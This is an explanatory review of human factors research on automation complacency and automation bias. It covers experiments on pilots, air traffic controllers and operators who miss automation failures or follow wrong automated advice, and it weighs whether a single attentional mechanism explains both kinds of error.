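# Do automation bias and automation complacency share one attentional mechanism?

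## Two kinds of error with reliable automation

In human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, automation complacency and automation bias are two kinds of error people make when they rely on machines that are usually right. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than one should, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. *Automation bias* means using an automated cue, such as an alarm or a recommendation, instead of finding and weighing information oneself. In both cases, the person has good reason to rely on the machine most of the time, which is part of why its occasional failures are hard to catch.

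The terms come from different research settings. Complacency comes from work on monitoring automated processes, such as an aircraft on autopilot. It began as a category for coding incidents in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which defined it as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance". Automation bias comes from research on decisions people make with the help of an aid. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier developed the idea in the 1990s and compared reliance on an aid to the other mental shortcuts people use to make judgments and choices.

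A car navigation aid can illustrate the errors that both lines of research try to explain. Suppose a driver has to leave the motorway at the next exit and the device fails to announce it. The exit sign is in plain view, but the driver goes past. This is an *omission error*, a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. Now suppose the device directs the driver the wrong way down a one-way street, and the driver turns in past a no-entry sign. This is a *commission error*, which means acting on incorrect automated advice.

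The road signs in this example are *raw data*, the information a person could use to judge the situation without the automation. In a cockpit the raw data are the gauges, and in a clinic they may be a scan or a patient's record. *Verification* means checking the automation's output against the raw data before accepting it, as when the driver glances at the sign before turning. A wrong instruction shows the driver when and what to check, but a missing announcement gives no cue, so the driver will catch it only by reading the signs all along the route.

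### Monitoring a process that runs by itself

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh ran the founding experiment on complacency. An earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the set-up. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They did two by hand, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to hold a set level. Automation handled the third, watching four gauges for malfunctions.

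A gauge's pointer drifted away from its normal position sixteen times in every ten-minute block. Usually the automation detected the drift, switched on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key within ten seconds. The experimenters asked participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for any malfunction it missed.

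The groups differed in whether the automation's reliability stayed constant. In one group, the automation caught 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and 56.25% for others throughout. In the other group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to produce more complacency. They drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter strengthens that attitude.

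In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates in practice sessions without automation, so the constant-reliability group had not started out worse at the task. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the variable-reliability group.

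The automation's failure rate made surprisingly little difference. Under constant reliability, participants who faced seven failures in each block detected no larger a share of them than those who faced two. The subgroups were small, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but the result counts against the idea that people missed failures simply because failures were rare.

The main evidence that attention was involved comes from a second experiment in the 1993 paper, in which participants only had to monitor. They detected nearly all the failures, and the steadiness of the automation no longer affected detection. People could evidently read the gauges well enough, but they missed failures when the joystick and the fuel pumps also needed their attention.

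If the variable-reliability group caught more failures by paying more attention to the gauges, we might expect it to have done worse on the manual tasks, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in 1992. Perhaps a few extra glances took too little attention to affect the scores noticeably. The researchers measured responses and not eye movements, so the experiment shows that people missed failures but doesn't directly show where they were looking at the time.

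### Deciding with the help of an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the corresponding experiment on automation bias in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research programme. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft in eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and followed their position on a map. They had to press the correct button when a pointer entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked waypoint.

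Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The rest used only the gauges and the map. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Aviation Today's trade-press account of the study, reports that the experimenters told both groups the instruments were 100% reliable and warned the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but not infallible.

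The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events in a session. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Neither group was prompted about these events, so the difference came from working with an aid that had announced nearly everything else.

On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, a commission error rate of about 65%, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six. This figure has no control group, since people without an aid have no directive to follow. It is evidence that commission errors were common, but it isolates the effect of automation less clearly than the comparison of omission errors does.

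Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. An organisation that looked only at average performance would install the aid, and would introduce errors that hardly occurred before. How useful the aid is also depends on what those 12 events are, which the average doesn't reflect because it counts a missed waypoint the same as a missed engine fire.

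Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain the errors well, either. The aid was right 94% of the time both in announcing events and in its directives, but users put both figures at only about 81 or 82% and followed it anyway. Those who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them hand over responsibility for the task, tended to make more omission and commission errors. That correlation is a first hint that the two kinds of error have something in common, though it could be an attitude to the aid rather than a way of attending to the gauges.

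### The same missed gauge under two names

The two experiments contain almost the same event. A pointer moves out of its normal range while the participant is busy with a joystick, and the automation gives no warning. The participant has ten seconds to notice and press a button, and often does not. This mistake falls under both concepts. The monitoring tradition treats it as a consequence of complacency, while by Skitka's definition it is an omission error, which she considers one of the two forms of automation bias.

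Commission errors, by contrast, seem to belong to automation bias alone, partly because of how researchers set up their tasks. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, the automation either corrected a fault or missed it. It never recommended a wrong action, so participants had no chance to make a commission error, and the experiment can't show whether complacency could cause one. However, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper that introduces a questionnaire on the subject, lists commission errors among the failures that complacency may produce.

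In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays the central role in both. The proposal is easy to follow for omission errors. A driver who is not reading the signs will miss an unannounced exit, and an operator who is not looking at the gauges will miss a drifting pointer.

Inattention is a less obvious explanation for commission errors. Skitka's definition covers both following a directive without verifying it and following it despite contrary information from other sources. The driver who turns into the one-way street may never have looked at the no-entry sign, or may have seen and understood it but concluded that the device must have data on a recent change to the road layout. In the second case, the driver noticed the sign but gave it too little weight. An intermediate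 possibility is that the driver looked at the sign while thinking about something else, so its meaning did not register.

All three drivers make the same turn. In Skitka's experiment, a student who ignored the gauges would have pressed the same button as one who read them but overruled them. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting errors. They also need evidence of what people looked at, what they took in, and how they interpreted it.

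The answer has practical consequences because people now use automated advice in many settings besides cockpits. In medicine, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to possible mistakes. The software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. The problem extends to newer AI tools. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

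If a single attentional mechanism produces both omission and commission errors, anything that gets people to look at the raw data, whether a change in the display, a lighter workload or a rule about checking, should reduce both. But if people often make commission errors after they have looked, more looking will not prevent those errors. Designers would then need one remedy to keep people watching when the automation gives no alert, and another to help them judge correctly when the automation conflicts with the raw data.

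An early attempt to prevent these errors had mixed results. In another experiment, Skitka tested 144 students on the same kind of simulated flight, some alone and some in pairs. One group received the usual instructions, which said they could check the aid's directives. A second group was told they had to check them. A third was told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These students were to monitor the instruments without waiting for a prompt and verify every directive. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

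Explaining the errors to students reduced only commission errors. Students who received the explanation made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given the usual instructions and 3.31 for those told only that they had to verify. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment and did not change significantly. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the presence of a second crew member reduced either kind of error.

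The training warned against both errors but reduced only one, which could mean that they have separate causes. It is also possible that the training changed where students looked in only one of the two situations. They may have learned to glance at the gauges whenever a directive appeared but continued to neglect them the rest of the time. In that case, inattention could still cause both errors.

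## How the 2010 attentional model works

Inattention can explain both kinds of error only if reliable automation makes people inattentive. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey propose that this happens through a chain of causes with two feedback loops. They apply this model both to monitoring an automated process and to taking advice from a decision aid.

### From a reliable system to an error

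The model begins with *complacency potential*, a person's tendency to pay less attention when using a particular automated system. This tendency depends on the system's properties (such as its reliability), the person's lasting traits (such as their attitude to technology), and their past experience with the system. For example, a driver may have a higher complacency potential with a navigation device that has been right for years than with an unfamiliar one in a hire car.

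Complacency potential has a different meaning in the questionnaire research, where *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as a general tendency to be complacent across many situations, similar to trust but distinct from it. In the 2010 model, such a trait is only one of the inputs to complacency potential. A person's questionnaire score could therefore stay the same for years while their complacency potential with one device rose and fell.

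How much of the work the system takes over also matters. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated NASA robotic arm. Participants steered the arm by hand, followed a line on the screen that showed the correct path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After training and six trials with perfect automation, the line led into a table. The autopilot's results were the best of the three while the line was correct and the worst when it was wrong.

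This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that also carried them out. With each aid, between 36% and 50% of students followed a wrong diagnosis, and the differences between aids were not significant. With only 14 students per aid, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

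In the model, task load and the person's current state, such as how tired they are, determine whether a tendency to attend less leads them to withdraw attention. Someone with nothing else to do may keep watching a system they trust completely. This fits the 1993 finding that people caught nearly all failures when monitoring was their only job.

Once people withdraw attention, their *situation awareness*, or current understanding of what is going on, declines. Wickens, a long-time co-author of Parasuraman, writes that this can happen because people look less at the process the automation is handling or because they understand less of what the automation is doing. The evidence for this link is modest. A meta-analysis he cites found a weak tendency for situation awareness to be lower when systems took over more of the work. He also points out that the correlation between lost awareness and poor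 responses to failures doesn't show that one causes the other.

Lost attention leads to an error only if the automation fails. A driver who has ignored the road signs for an hour has made no mistake if the navigation device has been right all along. If the device then fails, the kind of failure determines whether the driver makes an omission or a commission error. The two errors share a mechanism in the sense that everything before the failure is the same. Researchers can detect lost attention by counting errors only on the rare occasions when the automation fails. To detect it earlier, they have to measure what people look at.

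### What people learn from using an aid

Past experience affects complacency potential through the two feedback loops. When an aid gives good advice, the user trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. Because the aid is usually right, checking less saves effort without apparent harm, so the user checks even less next time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, compare this self-amplifying process to "learned carelessness". This process should be strongest with the most reliable aids, because skipping a check on them rarely has consequences.

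In the other loop, people who experience a failure trust the aid less and check it more. Reichenbach and colleagues expected this loop to be much stronger than the first, because earlier research had found that a single failure could considerably reduce trust.

People can learn from a failure only if they notice it. This may help explain why participants in the 1993 experiment whose automation had constant reliability did no better at catching failures when failures were more frequent. They missed most of the failures, and a missed one could easily have felt like uneventful use.

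Manzey and colleagues report the full results of the experiment that Reichenbach and colleagues designed to test the loops. In it, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid diagnosed it and offered to repair it. Before accepting, students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after either five or 20 correct ones. For half of the students, it had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start.

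That one early failure had a lasting effect. Only two of the 44 students who had experienced it (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%). In the longer sessions, students who had experienced it also opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students kept checking thoroughly as it did.

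The experiment provides much less evidence of learned carelessness. Students who had seen only correct diagnoses came to trust the aid more, but they did not check it significantly less as the session went on. They were also no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Three of 22 followed it after 20 correct diagnoses, compared with six of 22 after five. Manzey and colleagues conclude that both loops affected checking and errors, but their behavioural results support only the effect of failure. A two-hour session may be too short to make people careless, as they note that such effects usually take months or years to develop in real workplaces.

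People can also learn something quite narrow from a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, half also experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. When the aid later missed a fault, 18.2% of these students made an omission error, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

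The gap had almost disappeared by the next missed fault, when 22.2% of the students in the warning-only group made an omission error. Presumably the first missed fault had taught them what the warning had not. But experiencing missed alarms in training did not affect how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses or how often they followed a wrong one. They had learned to distrust the alarm but were no more suspicious of the diagnoses. Complacency potential may therefore vary between functions of the same system, making it narrower than the model's definition suggests.

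### Three ways to follow wrong advice

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three sources of commission error, which correspond to the three drivers who turned into the one-way street:

- *Incomplete checking*: the person accepts the advice without looking at all the raw data needed to verify it.
- *Looking without seeing*: the person views the decisive information but doesn't take it in.
- *Discounting*: the person notices information that contradicts the automation but gives it too little weight.

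The researchers classified errors in the life-support simulation using a record of mouse clicks and a questionnaire. The clicks showed which readings a student had opened. As soon as the student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the program stopped and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. If a student had opened every necessary reading but could not report them correctly, the researchers classed the error as looking without seeing. If the student could report that the readings contradicted the aid but had followed it anyway, they classed the error as discounting.

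Incomplete checking and looking without seeing both count as failures of attention. People who check incompletely withdraw *overt attention*, which is where they direct their eyes or clicks. People who look without seeing withdraw *covert attention*, which is the mental processing of what is in view. Discounting is a failure of judgment, because the person has the relevant information but weighs it badly.

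Parasuraman and Manzey exclude discounting from their model, along with cases in which the user doesn't know enough to check the automation. A new operator might read a flow meter correctly without knowing that the reading rules out the aid's diagnosis, and paying closer attention to the meter would not help. The experimenters tried to avoid this problem by training students for several hours and testing them before the experiment.

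Manzey and colleagues describe the model as covering complacency and "at least most kinds of automation bias", so it does not attribute all automation bias to inattention. Whether "most" is right depends on how common discounting is. The model is also open to a charge of circularity, because it leaves out the errors that attention can't explain.

### Adding up the sources of error

Parasuraman and Manzey offer their model as a heuristic framework for research, and it doesn't predict how many errors people will make. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents an earlier, computational model of the decline in monitoring, which is more exact but covers less. It reproduced several experimental findings, including the effect of varying the automation's reliability and the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator.

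A simple formula can show how the three sources of commission error add up. It is bookkeeping introduced here for that purpose and not part of the 2010 model. Suppose that an aid has given wrong advice. Let *s* be the chance that the person checks completely, and *n* the chance that someone who has checked completely registers what they checked. The chance of following the wrong advice is *e₁* after incomplete checking, *e₂* after looking without seeing, and *d* after noticing the contradiction. Then:

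P(error) = (1 − s)e₁ + s(1 − n)e₂ + snd

The formula includes *e₁* because someone who checks incompletely may still avoid an error if the part they do check reveals the contradiction. Similarly, *e₂* can be less than 1 because someone who looks without seeing may reject the advice for another reason.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of people check completely (*s* = 0.8) and 90% of those register what they checked (*n* = 0.9). Let *e₁* be 0.7, *e₂* be 0.9 and *d* be 0.05.

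| Source of error | Calculation | Share of all people |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | 0.2 × 0.7 | 14.0% |
| Looking without seeing | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 7.2% |
| Discounting | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 3.6% |
| Total | | 24.8% |

In this example, about a quarter of people follow the wrong advice, and around 85% of their errors are attentional. If a new display got everyone to check completely, the error rate would fall to 13.5%. The remaining errors would come from people who looked without seeing and people who discounted what they saw. If everyone also took in what they looked at, the rate would fall to 5%, the value of *d*, which is the lowest rate that better attention alone could achieve.

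How useful the attentional account is therefore depends heavily on *d*. If *d* were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, 57.2% of people would follow the wrong advice, and perfect attention would reduce that only to 50%.

The numbers may also affect each other in practice. A rule that forces people to open every reading would raise *s*, but it could lower *n* if they started clicking through them mechanically. Designers who measured only clicks would then overestimate how much the rule had helped.

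The same sum applies to omission errors if we treat a missing alarm as wrong advice. An operator might not look at the gauge, might look without registering the reading, or might notice the reading and conclude there can't be a problem because the alarm is silent.

### What the model predicts

If withdrawn attention causes both errors, people should look less at the raw data before they make either one. Researchers have to measure looking time before the failure as well as during it, because people who notice that something is wrong may then look longer at the raw data. If researchers measured it only during the failure, they could mistake an effect of noticing the problem for the cause of the error.

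This prediction is harder to test because a person whose mind has wandered may still look at all the right gauges without taking in the readings. Normal eye movements before an error therefore don't rule out an attentional cause.

A heavier workload or a long run of correct performance by the aid should also make both errors more common, with people missing more unannounced faults and following more wrong advice. But the comparison is fair only if the condition affects attention to both functions of the aid. The students who had experienced missed alarms became better at catching unannounced faults but no better at catching wrong diagnoses. That could mean the errors have different causes, or that the students paid more attention only to what the alarm was supposed to cover. Workload should be a clearer test, because extra tasks can take attention away from both functions.

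Conversely, restoring attention should reduce both errors. To test this, researchers need to confirm that an intervention changed what people looked at or took in, both when the aid gives advice and when it is silent.

Finally, few errors should remain once people have noticed evidence against the automation. In the formula, this means that *d* should be small.

### How much checking is enough?

Complacency means checking less than one should, so researchers need a standard for how much checking is enough, called a *normative benchmark*. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this problem in 2000, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. They objected that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal when the real problem may be poor system design. Even an operator who divides attention optimally between several displays will sometimes be looking elsewhere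 when a fault appears.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses the costs of different strategies to define the best way to monitor a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Applying this benchmark to existing data showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas learned carelessness should have made them less efficient.

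To set a benchmark for decision aids, Manzey and colleagues worked out which checks would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two interventions, such as changing a setting to see what happened. Each student's score was the proportion of these checks they completed before ordering a repair.

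The benchmark helped distinguish complacency from learning in the experiment comparing the three aids. As the session went on, students opened fewer of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, but they opened about 93.5% of the *necessary* readings throughout. They had mostly learned which readings they could safely skip. A simple count of the relevant readings they opened would have made them seem to grow more complacent.

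Monitoring is harder to benchmark because there is no particular diagnosis to verify and no point at which the job is finished. Bahner and colleagues measured complacency towards the alarm by counting how many readings students opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about 19 per minute, and the others about 14. The first group monitored more actively, but we can't tell whether either group monitored enough.

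One possible starting point for a benchmark of how often operators should check a display is SEEV, a model Wickens uses to predict where people will look. Its four factors are a display's *salience*, the *effort* of looking at it, how much people *expect* something to happen there, and the *value* of the task it serves. A benchmark might use only expectancy and value, because a gauge isn't more important to check just because it is bright or close by. But if the automation handles nearly every fault, operators have good reason to expect that few will need their attention. A benchmark that took this into account could recommend looking less often, and an operator who followed it perfectly would still miss some faults.

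## Whether people look less at the raw data before they err

The attentional model predicts that people look less at the raw data before they make either kind of error. Tests of the model usually start with where people look (overt attention) because that is easier to measure than what they take in.

### Air traffic controllers who missed a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. They had to detect conflicts, or pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together, sometimes from the radar display alone and sometimes with an aid that pointed out conflicts.

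In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. Missing that conflict was an omission error, because the aircraft were visible on the radar.

Eye movements showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it, while those who caught it had not, as the 2010 model predicts. This isn't simply because some people scan a radar less thoroughly than others, since a controller with poor scanning habits would presumably have had them both with and without the aid.

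Controllers who spotted the conflict may have kept looking at it, which would make them seem more attentive than they were before they spotted it.

The result also doesn't show why some controllers looked at the radar less. They may have trusted the aid to find the conflicts, or using the aid may have taken up their time. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of working controllers during competence checks. They suggest there may be a trade-off between searching for conflicts and examining the ones a detection tool presents.

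If so, a controller could miss one conflict because they were carefully checking others. Checking each conflict the tool reports makes them less likely to act on a false one, but leaves less time to find those the tool missed. Both errors would involve attention, but shifting it from checking reported conflicts to searching for unreported ones would make missed conflicts rarer and acting on false ones more common.

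### Looking at the gauges while the alarm is silent

How much people watch the raw data also depends on which mistakes they expect from the automation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to targets and reported on them, searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred during the experiment, each lasting 30 seconds.

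One group of pilots had no alerts, and a second had an audible alert that was always correct. The other two groups had alerts that were 60% reliable. In one, the alert missed three of the ten failures and gave one false alarm. In the other, it missed one failure and gave three false alarms. The researchers told pilots whether their alert was perfect and, if it wasn't, which mistake it would make more often.

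The table shows what Wickens and colleagues found. In quiet periods, pilots were only flying and monitoring. In busy periods, they were also inspecting something in the camera image.

| Alert | Share of looking time on gauges, quiet periods | Failures detected, busy periods | Average delay before looking at gauges, busy periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 92% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 100% | 4.5 seconds |
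| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 42% | 16 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 58% | 4 seconds |

The delay runs from the alert or, for pilots without one, from the failure itself.

Pilots with a perfect alert spent less than half the share of their looking time on the gauges that pilots without one did, and a larger share on the camera image. Looking less at the raw data wasn't complacency here, because they knew the alert was perfect and had no reason to check it. Pilots who expected misses looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alert.

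As Wickens and colleagues note, the extra looking doesn't seem to have helped the pilots with an alert detect failures. In busy periods they detected only 58% of failures, compared with 92% for pilots without an alert. They turned to the gauges quickly when the alert sounded, so most of the failures they missed were probably ones that didn't trigger it.

This may not count against the attentional account, because the researchers measured looking time and missed failures at different moments. The looking-time figures come from quiet periods, when every group detected all the failures, so more looking could not have helped. Failures were missed only in busy periods, and the researchers don't report how pilots divided their looking time then. The pilots may have watched the gauges carefully until something appeared in the camera image and then neglected them. The 2010 model allows for this,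 since it treats task load as one of the conditions that turn a tendency to attend less into a lapse.

The results for the group with frequent false alarms are harder to explain solely by whether or when pilots looked at the gauges. In busy periods, these pilots took about as long to look as pilots without an alert, but detected fewer than half as many failures. If the average delay leaves out alerts after which a pilot never looked, some of the gap in detection could still come from not looking. Otherwise, these pilots must often have looked at the gauges and failed to recognise or report the problem.

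In either case, they were slow because they trusted the alerts too little. They had learned that an alert often meant nothing, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that even after looking at the gauges, they spent an extra 7.5 seconds checking that the alert was genuine. A researcher who saw only that they were slow to look might have called them complacent. To understand why someone didn't look, we need to know what they believed about the automation.

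The gaze comparisons involved only about eight pilots per group. Each group's published shares of looking time also add up to more than 100% (between 104% and 111%), so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The clearest gaze result is the difference between pilots with a perfect alert and those without one.

### Opening each reading with a click

Eye tracking shows how long someone looked at a display, but not whether they looked at enough of it to judge a piece of advice. AutoCAMS, a spacecraft life-support simulation that Manzey and several colleagues have used in experiments, avoids this problem by hiding the raw data. Each reading appears only when the participant clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds.

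In the task Reichenbach and colleagues describe, the spacecraft normally keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within range by itself. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, a red light comes on, a clock starts, and the aid displays a diagnosis. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant has to control the affected system by hand. If the repair was wrong, the light stays red and the participant has to keep controlling the system by hand.

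While checking the diagnosis, participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random about twice a minute. Skipping a reading during the check therefore leaves more time for other tasks, as it would in a real control room.

The checking score is the share of necessary readings that a participant opens before deciding. It has a clear upper limit, and because readings stay hidden until opened, participants cannot check them in their peripheral vision without the score counting it.

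The method also has drawbacks. Clicking takes more effort than glancing, so people may check less in the simulation than they would in a cockpit where every gauge is visible. Participants may also look elsewhere during the ten seconds that a reading stays on the screen. The score counts only readings opened after the red light, so it measures how people verify advice, not how they watch for faults that the alarm misses.

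In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this method to compare people who followed a wrong diagnosis with people who rejected it. The 21% of participants who made this commission error had opened fewer of the necessary readings than the others. As with the air traffic controllers, the people who erred had looked at less of the raw data, but this time the automation had given them advice to check.

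Commission errors were much more common in the experiment on missed alarms that Bahner and colleagues published in the same year. Eighteen participants, about three quarters of the total, followed a wrong diagnosis. About 80% of those eighteen had not checked it completely.

We can't conclude from the 80% figure alone that incomplete checking caused the errors. We would also need to know how often the people who rejected the diagnosis had checked it incompletely. If nearly everyone in the experiment checked incompletely, most errors would follow an incomplete check even if checking made no difference. So few people avoided the error that the experiment could provide only a rough comparison.

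The share was lower in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment with 88 students. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and six of them had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened every reading they needed, so skipped readings can't explain their errors.

The overall rate of commission errors also varied, from 12.5% in that experiment to about 75% in the one on missed alarms. Both experiments used the same type of simulation, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often people follow wrong advice in general. The link between errors and incomplete checks is more consistent, though its strength also varies.

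Noticing the problem could again affect the comparison, because one student who sees an unexpected value may open several more readings to find out what is wrong, while another may stop as soon as one reading rules out the diagnosis. Researchers can avoid both effects by using each person's checks of earlier, correct diagnoses to predict whether they will later follow a wrong one.

### Training that improves only one kind of checking

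The two experiments that Bahner and her colleagues published in 2008 suggest that an experience that reduces complacency towards either alarms or advice doesn't also reduce complacency towards the other. If the two were a single state, it should reduce both.

In the experiment with Hüper, participants who experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who hadn't. In the other experiment, experiencing missed alarms during training made participants better at catching unannounced faults but had no effect on how thoroughly they checked diagnoses.

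Experience with failures can therefore improve how people check diagnoses, but experience with missed alarms doesn't seem to. The lack of an effect on diagnoses can't be explained by checking habits that are too fixed for training to change. It also makes a single mechanism less plausible, at least if that means a general level of attentiveness that rises and falls for the whole system.

The results fit better with a mechanism in which people learn what to expect from each function separately, but in the same way. They would direct their attention to wherever they had learned to expect failures. Complacency and automation bias would share this learning process without necessarily occurring together in the same person.

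These two versions of the model make different predictions about individuals. If attentiveness is general, people who rarely look at the gauges between alarms should also tend to skip readings when they check a diagnosis. With separate records, the two habits could be unrelated once people had enough experience with each function. AutoCAMS is well suited to testing this because it logs how many readings people open before a fault and how completely they check the diagnosis afterwards.

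A comparison across two experiments is also weaker than one within a single experiment. The training conditions weren't tested against each other, and the rates of commission error were very different. A better design would randomly expose some participants to missed alarms and others to wrong diagnoses, then measure both kinds of checking in everyone. It would also show whether experience with wrong diagnoses makes people watch more closely for missed alarms. The effect could run in only one direction, for example if wrong advice made people suspicious of the whole system but a missed alarm made them suspicious only of the alarm.

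### Even attention, uneven detection

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* that people don't always keep separate track of how reliable each automated display is. In their experiment, 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. If people look less at automation they have found more reliable, the 95% display should have received the least attention.

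Participants divided their attention about equally between the three displays throughout the experiment, and they detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as *system-wide trust*, meaning that people form one impression of the automation as a whole and apply it to every part.

This seems to conflict with Bahner and her colleagues' finding that participants treated the alarm and the diagnoses very differently. One possible explanation is that an alarm and a diagnosis have different functions, so people can easily tell which has failed. Three displays with the same function are easier to think of as one system. To learn that one of them is less reliable, people have to notice failures and keep a rough count for each display. They may not manage this while doing other work, particularly if they overlook many of the failures.

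The experiment therefore counts against the claim that people adjust how much they look at each display according to its reliability. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that inattention causes omission errors. All the participants had the same mix of displays, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have looked if the whole system had been more or less reliable. They divided their attention evenly among the displays, but they may still have looked too little at all of them.

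Participants in the same experiment failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This difference could arise even if detection depends on where people look, because a false alarm prompts people to look and a miss doesn't. The same overall amount of looking can therefore be enough to catch most false alarms but too little to catch most misses.

How people spread out their looks also matters. Suppose someone spends 6% of their time looking at a gauge, and a fault on it stays visible for 30 seconds. If they look for one second every 17 seconds, they will always look at the gauge at least once during the fault. If they look for five seconds every 83 seconds, they will look during only about 42% of faults. Researchers who reported only the share of time spent looking would see no difference between these two patterns.

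Whole-session averages are even less informative if people look at the wrong times. Someone who knows that automation tends to fail in certain conditions can focus their attention on those conditions. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied automation whose reliability depended on context. Their work suggests that people are more likely to be complacent when they have no explanation for the automation's behaviour. If an explanation helps people choose when to look, it could reduce omission errors without increasing total looking time.

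*Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) goes beyond averages by comparing different ways in which air traffic controllers failed to detect a warning. The controllers' eye movements differed with the type of failure. The system had given the warnings they missed, so these weren't omission errors in the sense used here. But the same approach could help separate operators who never looked at a gauge from those who looked and didn't register the reading.

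Trust seems to be related to how much people monitor a single automated system. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, 35 people used a simulator of highly automated driving while doing another task that required looking away from the road. Drivers who said they trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less. This supports an early step in the model, from attitude to attention, but it doesn't show that drivers who looked less were more likely to miss a failure.

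Trust can also recover over time without people checking less, as it did for the students who kept checking thoroughly after an early failure. A driver or operator who says they trust a system may therefore still be monitoring it closely because it failed long ago.

### Does looking less cause the errors?

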